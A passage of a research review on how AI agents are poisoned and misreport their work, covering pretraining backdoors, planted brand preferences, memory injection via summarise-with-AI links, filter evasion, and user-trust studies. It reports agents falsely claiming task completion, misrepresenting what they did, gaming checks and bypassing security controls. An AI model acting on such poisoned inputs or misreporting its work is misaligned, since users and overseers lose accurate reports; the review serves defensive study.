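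Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, extended the test to working agents. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of three small models, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The rate was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. Without the trigger, the agents almost never ran the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tasks.

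This attack took far more than 250 documents. By Hu and colleagues' figures, 0.1% of the text is about half a million documents. With a rarer trigger, cutting the number of documents to 2,500 lowered the success rate from 20.0% of prompts to 1.4%, with one training run at each level. The planted behaviour was also a fixed command, and the study does not show whether an attacker could plant behaviour that varies with the situation, such as a slanted product comparison.

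*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often text posted in a public web comment would reach a training set. About 3.4% of pages had comment sections, text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. An attempt would therefore succeed on about 0.13% of pages, so getting 250 comments into the data would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. The estimate is based on simulated comments and one openly published set of filters, and commercial developers may filter differently.

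They then planted preferences between rival companies, such as Citroën over Renault, in 0.1% of the training text. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the promoted company in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After ordinary fine-tuning, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%, so most of the bias was gone. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect. Graf and colleagues warn that languages with less text on the web may be easier to saturate.

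In these experiments, larger models retained a triggered command better but lost a general brand preference more completely. Later training may be more likely to remove a planted behaviour if it covers that behaviour. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training switched off a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. Hu and colleagues' backdoor, in which a file path sets off a command, survived training on preference data from the same public collection. That collection teaches models to refuse harmful requests, so it directly opposes the first backdoor but has little bearing on the second.

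### Poisoned examples and votes

Fine-tuning uses much less data than pretraining, and some of it comes from contractors, other models or users. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on short, ordinary-looking answers written by another model that had a hidden preference. The answers never openly referred to what that model preferred. GPT-4.1 still picked up the preference, and in one test it named Ronald Reagan in 80% of answers to questions about its favourites.

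In most of these tests, the attacker supplied the entire dataset. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, the attack's success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, not the number. Souly and colleagues found the opposite. A large dataset gives a developer a lot of protection if the share matters, but none if only the number does. Which one matters probably depends on what the attacker wants to plant, since clean data competes much less with a rare trigger than with a general preference.

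Feedback is open to more people. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who controls only their own prompts, upvotes and downvotes. Training on those votes led a 7-billion-parameter model to state invented facts to other users, with no noticeable loss of general ability. The most striking results come from a different test, in which the attacker wrote the training examples directly. In that test, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open ones.

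In that study, 200 of the 2,000 votes were poisoned. A popular chatbot collects far more feedback, so 200 votes would be a tiny share of it. A model that learns to prefer an answer also won't necessarily write it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a tenth of the preference pairs favoured hostile remarks about AI, and the preference carried over only partly to what the models wrote.

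### Preferences planted in memory

Many assistants save facts and preferences for later conversations. If an outsider can add an entry, the assistant may treat it as the user's own wish. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft (2026) found 31 real businesses attempting this with 50 different prompts. The businesses were in fields including health, finance and legal services. They put the prompts in links and buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI, and each prompt also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

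Microsoft did not measure how often the attempts worked. It says only that success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in its own Copilot. It also warns that an assistant that has learned to trust a website may trust the comments strangers leave there.

Controlled studies confirm that agents can store such entries. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), outside content caused ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to save invented facts about the user. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens afterwards. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked through series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, carrying over only what its memory system retrieved. The researchers intervened once, by adding a malicious instruction to a tool result in the first task. The table covers 93 series that began with an empty memory.

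| Memory system | Instruction stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that carried it out | Series affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |

Nearly all the systems stored the instruction, so the differences between them came mainly from what they retrieved and whether the agent then acted on it. Tailoring the wording to each memory system raised the share of series affected to between 30% and 71%.

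The effect is weaker when the memory already holds many ordinary conversations. With about 50 stored, the agent carried out the instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and in none with Letta. But each series contained many tasks, and with Memora 45% of the series still had at least one affected task. In three of the five systems, the agent also became worse at recalling the user's genuine history. The benchmark does not separately measure slanted recommendations, so it is better evidence that one exposure can have lasting effects than of how often a buyer would get bad advice.

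These rates are lower than some earlier ones. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites work in which attacks reportedly stored the poison over 95% of the time and succeeded over 70% of the time on most datasets, but argues that the conditions were largely idealised. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and found Hermes much easier to poison because it saves more freely and loads its saved memory into every session. Both behaviours also make an agent more useful on long projects.

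### Tools and subagents

A tool or subagent can corrupt an agent's report without changing the agent's model or memory. If a price-comparison tool hides a rival's discount, or a subagent leaves out a product review that mentions overheating, the main agent may pass on the misleading result without itself being deceptive.

The evidence on this route is mostly indirect. As described earlier, badly worded search results and unchecked claims from subagents can already cause an agent to misinform the user, and a hostile tool could presumably do at least as much harm. Attackers already compromise software that developers install. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a May 2026 report by the security company Socket on a cryptocurrency theft campaign that hit 34 software packages. This evidence doesn't show how often a compromised tool or subagent changes what the user is told, or how long the change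 goes unnoticed.

### What the defences assume

Liu and colleagues propose building anomaly detection and provenance tracking into agent training to identify suspicious data and manipulated rewards, but they do not test either method.

Anomaly detection assumes that poisoned data looks unusual, which is only sometimes true. Draganov and colleagues' filters caught every example in an older attack that used an odd trigger word. Against their own attack, no filter in the main comparison removed more than 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about the rate at which the filters flagged clean data. One filter was a language model that had a full description of the attack and its target, yet GPT-4.1 trained on the data it had cleaned still named Reagan in 64% of answers. The researchers had already discarded whatever a similar filter flagged, as an attacker who knew the defence would do.

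Other detectors compare new data with a set that the developer believes to be clean. *SAGE* (2026) cites tests on image classifiers in which five such defences failed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) also concludes that most defences applied during training are largely ineffective against poisoned data that looks statistically normal.

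A filter that removes 90% of an attacker's documents may still leave enough for the attack to succeed. If the attacker plants 2,500, then 250 remain, which was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiment. A developer can also examine the finished model. Direct questions detected a problem in every evaluation of Draganov and colleagues' openly biased models, but they also raised false alarms in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. They worked much less well when the bias needed a trigger.

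Provenance tracking lets developers judge data by its source, which can help when the text itself looks innocent. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous comments, separating comments from the main text, and flagging material that appears between two crawls of the same page. They did not test these proposals, let alone against an attacker who knew which sites the developer preferred. The approach also assumes accurate records and trustworthy sources, but Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text taken from Wikipedia, which most developers would consider a good source. Provenance records can still help when an attack is not caught in time, because a developer who later discovers a bad source can find out which models were trained on it.

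For memory, Microsoft advises users to look through what their assistant has saved and delete anything they don't recognise. This relies on the user remembering to look and on the entry seeming out of place. A buyer might notice an entry that names a company as the best supplier, but miss one that says they care most about some obscure feature. Deleting the entry may also not be enough, because the system may have copied it. In *MemoryDojo*, 18% to 40% of the later tasks that retrieved the untailored instruction got at least part of it from copies the system had made since. No one has tested user review against an attacker who writes entries to look familiar. *Hidden in Memory* did test warnings in the assistant's own instructions, and found that their protection was inconsistent across models and adaptive attacks.

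Signed tools carry a digital signature that identifies the publisher and reveals later tampering. The signature helps if someone alters a tool on its way to the user, but not if the publisher is dishonest or someone has stolen its signing key. For example, a seller could sign a comparison tool that always favours its own products. None of the studies above tested signing. Qi and colleagues recommend giving each tool only the permissions it needs, running it in isolation and keeping records that reveal tampering. These measures limit what a bad tool can do and help investigators afterwards, but the buyer can't use them to detect a false price.

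### Rare manipulation and everyday mistakes

These risks are arguably remote compared with ordinary errors. More than a third of the everyday coding reports described earlier contained an unfaithful claim, even though no attacker was involved. The pretraining experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones, the attacker controlled all the data in the most effective fine-tuning attack, and Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes. None of this work shows a commercial agent giving worse recommendations because someone had poisoned its training data.

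However, the pattern of errors matters as well as their frequency. Suppose an agent makes ten million recommendations a year, that ordinary mistakes spoil 5% of them, or 500,000, and that a poisoned model would spoil 20%, or two million. With a 1% chance of poisoning each year, the expected number spoiled by poisoning is 20,000, and the chance would have to reach 25% to match the number spoiled by ordinary mistakes. But if poisoning did occur, the two million bad recommendations would arrive together and all favour the same seller. Repeating the request would not expose the problem, since every run uses the same model.

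Ordinary mistakes are currently the greater worry for the buyer. Memory is worth checking now because companies are already trying to influence it and reviewing the saved entries takes a few minutes. A developer has more reason to worry about training data than the expected number alone would justify, because removing a planted behaviour may require retraining the model.

Persistence also makes innocent mistakes worse. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) examines how routine conversations, without an attacker, cause lasting, harmful changes to an agent's stored state. If an agent wrongly notes that the buyer needs to run medical equipment, it could recommend oversized batteries for months. Recording the source of each memory entry would help the buyer correct that mistake, as well as any entry planted by an attacker.

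## What checking can and cannot confirm

Checking an agent's report involves four separate questions, and passing one check is no evidence of passing the next. Suppose the agent reports to the buyer that it read twenty reviews, that the power station it recommends stores 2 kilowatt-hours, and that this power station is the safest choice.

| Question | What the checker compares | How the report could pass and still mislead |
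|---|---|---|
| Does the report match the transcript? | The report with the agent's recorded actions | The agent did open twenty reviews, but the one it cites gives a capacity of 1.5 kilowatt-hours |
| Does the claim match its source? | The sentence with the cited page | The page does give 2 kilowatt-hours, but a seller planted it |
| Does the source match the world? | The page with other sources or a measurement | The capacity is right, but none of the reviews tested safety |
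| Does the agent know when to abstain? | The evidence it has with the evidence its conclusion needs | The agent declines to judge safety, but it opened only eight reviews |

### Tying each claim to a recorded action

A claim-to-evidence ledger reorganises a transcript so that a reader can start from a claim and find the action behind it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes one that runs alongside a coding agent. Ordinary software copies every message, tool call and result into records that point back to the transcript. A language model then groups the records into steps and joins them with labelled links, showing for example that a command produced a table or that a result supports a claim. To check the battery's capacity, a reader would follow the link from the claim to a page visit and see what the page contained.

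In one demonstration, an agent added a function to a software library and reported a single passing test run. The ledger showed that the tests had passed and what each had covered. An early run tested the function's main behaviour, and a later one tested a fix for missing inputs.

Kim and colleagues present two such demonstrations but don't measure how often the links are correct. The records are dependable because software copies them, but the model infers the links and can get them wrong. A false link could make an unsupported claim look proven to a reader who doesn't open the record.

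A ledger also starts from the claims an agent made, so it is less useful for finding omissions. *ClaimReceipt* therefore requires a list, fixed in advance, of what the record should cover. If the list contains the buyer's twenty links, the checker can spot any link without a page visit. When the record cannot settle a claim, the checker should leave it undecided. Yang and colleagues had to do this for 56 of the 395 disputed claims they collected from coding sessions.

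FaithDetector uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out each checkable claim in a report and compare it with the record. Its developers tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports, and 484 of the claims were unfaithful. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. These rates imply that it missed 63 unfaithful claims and raised 42 false alarms, about one for every ten reports. When they just asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims, it caught only 60% of them, and 79% of its alarms were correct.

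Whether a claim counts as confirmed depends on the standard of proof. FaithDetector correctly flagged an agent's claim to have built a list with "infinite scroll", because the list had a button for loading more items. It also flagged a claim that installing some software had created a file, because the agent never looked for the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted that claim because the installation normally creates the file, so the flag counted as an error. The test left out claims that the annotators couldn't settle, so FaithDetector's accuracy on the hardest cases is unknown.

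### Detecting misreports from a model's internal states

Instead of comparing an agent's report with the transcript, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, use the model's internal computations to predict whether the agent will falsely report that it completed the task. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers that represent what it has read so far. A small statistical classifier, called a probe, learns to make the prediction from those numbers.

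Researchers trained probes on three small open models, using 3,210 runs, of which 940 ended in a false report of completion. Each probe combines the model's internal state at the first step, over the last few steps and at the final report. The probes caught 83% to 88% of the false reports, and 73% to 78% of their alarms were correct. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5, they scored 0.91 to 0.93, compared with at most 0.84 for two older language models acting as judges.

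The share of correct alarms would be lower if false reports were rarer. If 50 of 1,000 reports were false, a probe with roughly these error rates would catch about 42 of them but also raise about 110 false alarms, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be wrong. That may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the agent recheck its work, but not if it blocks the report.

MCAIR uses the alarm in the first way. When the estimated risk exceeds 50%, it prompts the agent to review what it actually obtained and to disclose any failure or substitute source. This reduced the average share of false reports from 57% to 16% in two models. In Qwen3-8B, an instruction to be honest lowered the share from 81% (under a prompt not to give up) to 33%, and adding MCAIR lowered it to 10%. But these tests used only tasks that the agent could not complete, so they don't show how often the correction would make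 an agent withdraw a true report of success.

The probes also transferred poorly to some new tasks. For Qwen3-8B, a probe trained without web research examples scored 0.498 on web research, no better than guessing. A few labelled examples of each kind raised the score to 0.84. In another case, an agent had to find an answer in a presentation that contained only random text. It answered "Philosopher's Stone" without mentioning that the text was random, and the probe estimated a 0.04% risk of a false report.

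A developer can run a probe during the task, which adds less than a fifth of a millisecond per step. Commercial services don't normally give users access to a model's internal states, so the buyer can't run one.

A report may match the transcript perfectly and still contain wrong findings. In the file-review test by Smyth and colleagues, agents that touched every file still missed about a third of the planted defects.

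### Checking and correcting citations

An automatic citation checker can run tests like those in *Cited but Not Verified* before the user sees the report. If a cited page doesn't support the report's claim, the agent can cite a better page, weaken the claim or delete it.

Dead links are easy to find, as the link-testing tool described earlier showed, but judging whether a source supports a claim is less reliable. Singha Roy and colleagues used a model to find overstated conclusions, and one of the human reviewers often disagreed with it. A checker of this kind is therefore more useful for choosing which citations a person should read than for giving a final verdict.

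A checker can also pass a claim by finding one sentence that supports it and overlooking another that limits it. A review might list a battery capacity of 2 kilowatt-hours in its specifications but report 1.6 in its own test. Searching the page for objections as well as support, as Singha Roy and colleagues do, would help catch such conflicts.

An agent told that its citation failed a check may search for any page that agrees with its sentence, and a page planted by a seller may be the easiest to find. The corrected report would then pass the check while relying on a worse source. It is safer to have the agent reconsider the claim before it looks for another citation.

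Luo and colleagues point out that one polluted conclusion can appear among dozens of correct citations. If a report has 50 citations and the buyer checks five at random, the sample has a 10% chance of including the one that leads to the planted page. Even then, the buyer would find a page that fully supports the claim.

### Answering from each source separately

One way to limit a planted page's influence is to stop it from affecting how the model reads the other pages. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that does this for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from fetched passages. The method, RobustRAG, divides the passages into groups, gets a separate answer from each, and combines the answers.

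The combining step has to be secure too, because a model that read all the answers together could be misled by a false one. In one version, software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. The model then writes the final answer from the most frequent keywords without seeing the passages again. Another version averages the model's next-word probabilities across the separate groups.

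An agent that reads each source separately and takes a vote can guarantee that a limited number of planted sources won't change the result. Suppose it reads ten reviews, and seven favour power station A while three favour B. An attacker who replaces one of the seven makes the vote six to four, so A still wins. Replacing two makes it five to five, and A no longer has a majority. Each replacement cuts the lead by two votes, so a lead of *m* votes survives *r* replacements only if *m* is greater than 2*r*. The guarantee holds whatever the planted reviews contain, including hidden instructions, because each can affect only its own vote.

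On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly with no attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote. They mainly considered one malicious passage among ten. Across their experiments, the method reduced the success rate of actual attacks from over 90% to about 10%. The models tested, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are old, but the reasoning behind the guarantee also applies to newer ones.

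Majority voting among sources depends on useful, honest sources outnumbering malicious ones, and on an attacker being unable to change several votes at once. Suppose seven of ten reviews favour product A and three favour product B, but four of the seven copied their figures from the same test. If an attacker falsifies that one test, all four could switch, and B would win seven to three. A seller who owns several websites can likewise cast several votes.

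Honest sources can also make the same mistake, for example if all ten reviewers repeat the manufacturer's stated capacity without measuring it. A majority count also discards rare information, such as the one review that mentions overheating, just as a prompt that demands several sources does. Reading sources separately therefore works better for answering a question with a single widely reported answer than for finding problems that most reviewers missed.

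### Checking facts against trusted sources

Counting sources cannot correct an error that most of them share. Liu and colleagues propose that agents check facts in real time against already trusted sources. FActScore, an established method that Yang and colleagues cite, breaks a text into single facts and checks each against a chosen body of knowledge.

The difficulty in checking is deciding which source to trust for which fact. A manufacturer's specification sheet is a good source for a portable power station's weight but a poor one for how long its battery lasts. An official recall list can confirm that a model has been recalled, but a model's absence from the list does not prove that it is safe. No reference work lists the best power station for a particular buyer, so fact-checking can test the facts behind a recommendation but not the recommendation itself.

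*Who Verifies the Tools?* reports an experiment on how much verified facts help models spot false answers. Agents had written 46 false answers after a search tool misreported how much it had searched or found. Other models then judged these answers, using either the tool's output alone or the output and verified facts. The table shows how often they accepted a false answer.

| Question the verifier had to answer | Tool output only | Tool output and verified facts |
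|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

The verifiers needed both the facts and the right question to catch wrong answers. When asked only whether an answer was supported, they often accepted one that matched the tool's output even though the added facts contradicted it. This result is a best case for fact-checking because the experimenter supplied the facts that mattered. A real fact-checker has to find those facts itself, and its search may return the same planted pages.

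### Deciding when not to answer

If the evidence is too weak, the agent should say so. The simplest method is selective answering, in which the agent answers only if its confidence reaches a threshold. A higher threshold makes its answers more accurate but reduces its coverage, the share of questions it answers.

Suppose an agent would get 76 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. These invented figures show what happens as the threshold rises.

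| Minimum confidence | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 76 | 24 | 76% |
| 50% | 90 | 73 | 17 | 81% |
| 70% | 70 | 62 | 8 | 89% |
| 90% | 40 | 38 | 2 | 95% |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 70% avoids nine wrong answers but withholds 11 right ones. Raising it from 70% to 90% avoids only six more wrong answers and withholds another 24 right ones. The second increase makes sense only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as withholding a right one.

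The gain in accuracy depends on agents being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, and some of the agents described earlier barely were. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, only about 30 of the 40 answers above the highest threshold would be right.

A research agent can also keep searching, but it often misjudges when to stop. *DoGBench* (2026) reports a SeekBench finding that search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. Agents can also search for too long. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), they rarely acted on their own judgement that a source was useless. When agents were told their action limit, doubling it from eight to 16 roughly doubled their calls to a failing source without increasing their success rate.

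Neither stating the stopping rule nor giving the agents a running count of useless results solved this, so the software around the model may have to decide when to stop. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) describes a procedure for this called Certify. It searches for one requirement at a time and links each passage it finds to the requirement that the passage meets. Fixed logical rules then determine whether the evidence is complete, without another call to the model. For the buyer, the requirements might be capacity, weight, price and a safety test. If the agent had sources for everything except the safety test, it would search for a test next, and decline to call the unit safe if it found none.

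Certify was more accurate at choosing when to answer than search agents and models that judge whether evidence is sufficient, on three sets of questions that require facts from several documents. But a shopping request is harder to turn into a fixed list of requirements than a factual question. A false safety test on a planted page could also supply the last missing piece of evidence, and the agent would then answer using evidence that was complete but partly false.

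### Checkers that share a blind spot

Most of these checks rely on another language model, which can also make mistakes. Using a model from a different company is a sensible precaution against errors that come from training, but it doesn't help if both models read the same incomplete text.

In another test in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, three verifiers judged 30 false answers about what a search had covered, how many results existed, or how certain an estimate was. All three accepted every answer when they saw the tool's original, incomplete wording, and rejected the same answers when the wording included the missing details. Verifiers from other companies also accepted 92% to 95% of the false answers of these kinds that agents had written themselves. A checker therefore needs its own access to the database, the files or the web, not just a copy of what the agent saw.

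Judges can also give too much weight to style. As described earlier, confident closing language appeared to make failed runs look successful. Yang and colleagues cite a related case in which a model learning to predict the output of software tools began adding assurances of success to its predictions. This raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate. But tone alone doesn't always work. In another experiment they cite, a fixed persuasive response with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons, while responses structured to exploit the judge won more often.

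### Checking in teams of agents

Adding agents doesn't guarantee more checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating more patients catches more cases but costs more, and no program could meet both the safety target and the budget.

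With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five or less for two other models. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. How a model performs alone is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform in a team.

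The transcripts suggest why the teams did worse on sepsis. Their members were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem if they noticed it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in performance. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, because each agent did its own part and none took charge of the whole. This explanation fits the news task less well.

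Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better but gave uneven results for two of the five models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. The specification seems to have made the agents' decisions more cautious, though it did not lead to more testing.

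The experiments used only Anthropic's models, and the tasks forced a choice between safety and another goal, so part of the gap may reflect different priorities rather than missed errors. The experiments did not include research reports, but teams of research agents often divide the work in a similar way, with one agent searching, another reading and a third writing. Each could do its part correctly while none compares the finished recommendation with the buyer's request. Someone building such a team could assign that comparison to one agent and let it reopen the search or hold back the report.

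## Effects on users' trust and satisfaction

The buyer rarely sees the results of such checks. Users often don't discover an agent's failures, and some failures even make them trust it more. This complicates Liu and colleagues' claim that bad information makes users less confident in an agent and less satisfied with it.

### Trust, reliance and satisfaction

Trust is an attitude. The buyer trusts the agent if they expect it to help them choose well but can't be sure that it will. Reliance is behaviour, such as buying the power station that the agent recommends. John Lee and Katrina See drew this distinction in an influential 2004 review of trust in automation, and later research has kept it. For example, *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) distinguishes believing that a partner is able, well-meaning and honest from deciding to depend on that partner. Satisfaction is the buyer's judgement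 of the whole experience, including how quickly and pleasantly the agent answered.

A buyer may follow the advice of an agent they doubt, or be delighted with its recommendation until the first power cut.

Losing some trust in an agent can leave a user's trust better calibrated, so it does not always harm the user, even if the company selling the agent sees it as a harm. Suppose the agent picks a suitable power station 75% of the time, but the buyer believes it does so 95% of the time. If an error lowers the buyer's estimate to 80%, the estimate becomes more accurate. But if the error lowers it to 40%, the buyer now underestimates the agent by 35 percentage points, having previously overestimated it by 20.

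### Complaints from people who keep using AI

In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, unreliability was the most common concern among 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries, who talked to an AI interviewer in December 2025. This category includes invented facts, fake citations and the burden of checking, and 26.7% of users raised it. Sycophancy concerned 10.8%. Across the whole interview, 37% mentioned that unreliability gets in the way of good decisions, and most of them had seen this happen, while 22% mentioned that AI helps people make better decisions.

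But many people who complain about unreliability also find AI useful. Nearly half of the lawyers had experienced unreliability themselves, yet lawyers also reported the highest rates of real benefits for decision-making. Worry about jobs and the economy predicted a person's overall view of AI better than any other concern, including unreliability.

The people interviewed were active Claude users, so the interviews left out anyone who had lost trust and stopped using it. The interviewer asked how AI might develop in ways that went against what interviewees valued, not whether their trust had fallen. In a separate survey by Anthropic, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, but people can distrust a company and still believe its chatbot's answers.

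### Failures reported by users of agents

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied people who delegate work to agents. They searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for cases where an agent had carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. They excluded complaints that an agent simply could not do something. A language model found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories. When checked against human labels, the model's labels were right 95% of the time on average, but it found only about two-thirds of the failures.

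The most common complaint was that an agent kept running without making progress (15.4% of reported failures). Ignored instructions made up 13.0%, and departures from the expected course of the work 11.5%. Execution misrepresentation, in which the agent gives a false account of what it did, came fourth at 10.3%. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that file as updated. Citations and other references that didn't match their source made up only 0.8%.

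These shares reflect what people post about, which may differ from what happens to them most often. Coding communities also dominate the sample. Mittal and colleagues therefore surveyed 73 experienced users of agents, nearly half of them software engineers. Each user read short scenarios illustrating five of the categories and said whether they had experienced each kind of failure. The table compares the two sources for seven categories.

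| Failure | Share of failures reported on Reddit | Survey participants who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on without progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Expresses more certainty than it should | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Exposes private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |
| Passes a check without doing what the user wanted | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
| Defers to the user despite contrary evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
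| Flatters or apologises too much | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Bypasses a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |

Across all 23 categories, the two measures were almost unrelated. Unaided recall was also unreliable. Before they saw any scenarios, participants had to describe a time when an agent let them down, and only 36 of the 73 gave a specific example of a delegation failure. Nobody mentioned flattery, although 13 of the 16 people who later read a scenario about it had experienced it. A company that only asks users what went wrong will therefore miss much of what they have experienced.

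Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They generally expected the more serious failures to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). They rated execution misrepresentation as both serious and hard to notice. These ratings are impressions, and people may regard a failure as more serious because it is hidden. The counts of past experience are probably too low for hidden failures, because participants could not report failures they never noticed.

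One result seems to contradict Liu and colleagues. Participants who had experienced a failure were 0.87 points more willing, on a five-point scale, to delegate in future than those who considered it plausible but had never experienced it. They also rated the failure as less serious and easier to notice. Mittal and colleagues connect this to a known pattern in which people making decisions about risk give more weight to a danger they have read about than to one they have experienced.

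Another explanation is that the study recruited people who still use agents, which excluded anyone who gave up on them after a bad failure. Participants' average frequency of use was 4.73 out of 5. The failures they had experienced may also have been milder than the ones in the scenarios. The study therefore shows that many people keep using agents after a failure, but not that failures make people more willing to delegate.

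People who keep using an agent may still trust its reports less. After an agent changed more than it was asked to, one participant was still somewhat likely to delegate again, but began reviewing every change "rather than trusting the agent's summary of what it changed".

### When users learn that an answer was wrong

People's reactions to errors they know about vary widely. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of roughly 200 people, 49% said their experiences with hallucinations had not changed their trust. Another 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some of the last group hadn't known about hallucinations until the survey showed them an example. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Like the results from Mittal and colleagues, this suggests that hearing about a failure can damage trust more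 than experiencing one.

The type of error also affects trust. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) recorded how people reacted when a chatbot made an error and then apologised. After a hallucination, 17.5% expressed distrust and 20.1% said their trust would depend on the chatbot's future performance, but another 20.1% accepted that AI makes mistakes. After an ordinary factual error, only 9.2% expressed distrust, while 11.8% blamed the user's own input or behaviour and so had no reason to trust the chatbot less.

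*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people followed an assistant's advice, whereas surveys rely on people's accounts of their own trust. In the first three experiments, psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. For the first four, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. The table shows how often students then switched to its answer.

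| Experiment | Did students learn the right answer after each conversation? | Model had always been right | Model had been right half the time | Model had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Third | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

When students learned the right answers, they relied much less on a model that had been wrong, but without those answers the model's past accuracy made no reliable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment could easily be due to chance, since each group had only about 40 to 60 people.

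In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student felt unsure about, and about 40% might have switched answers by chance. The third experiment was a harder test of the model's influence because its last question was one the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. After the model had given four wrong answers that nobody corrected, it still persuaded nearly half of these students to abandon a correct belief.

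In the second experiment, the students judged that the model that was always wrong had made slightly more errors than the one that was always right (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally often.

Knowing the subject also gave students some protection against false claims. On the first question, which students had answered confidently, the model persuaded them 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. On the final questions of the first two experiments, which students were unsure about, true claims had no such advantage. The buyer, who knows little about batteries, is closer to the unsure students.

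Even when students learned that the model had been wrong, they couldn't tell why. Students whose model was always wrong rated honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). Similarly, a buyer who learns that a recommendation was bad may not know whether the agent was careless or a seller had manipulated it.

This experiment differs from ordinary use in important ways. The researchers instructed the model to persuade and allowed it to invent information, and conversations in the first experiment lasted just over a minute on average. Real agents are also seldom wrong every time. However, real users rarely get immediate corrections. The buyer may not learn how well the battery lasts until a year later, and by then a fault could have several causes.

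### Contradictions, citations and warnings

Users who notice a contradiction can tell that something is wrong even if nobody gives them the right answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) identifies inconsistencies in a model's explanation as one of the cues people use to judge whether it is reliable. This cue is useful when the answer is wrong, but it could also lead someone to reject a right answer because its explanation is inconsistent.

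The evidence about contradictions between separate runs is weaker, because these studies did not test what happens when users see two different reports. Many buyers ask once and act on the answer, so an agent that recommends a different power station each day could still keep their trust.

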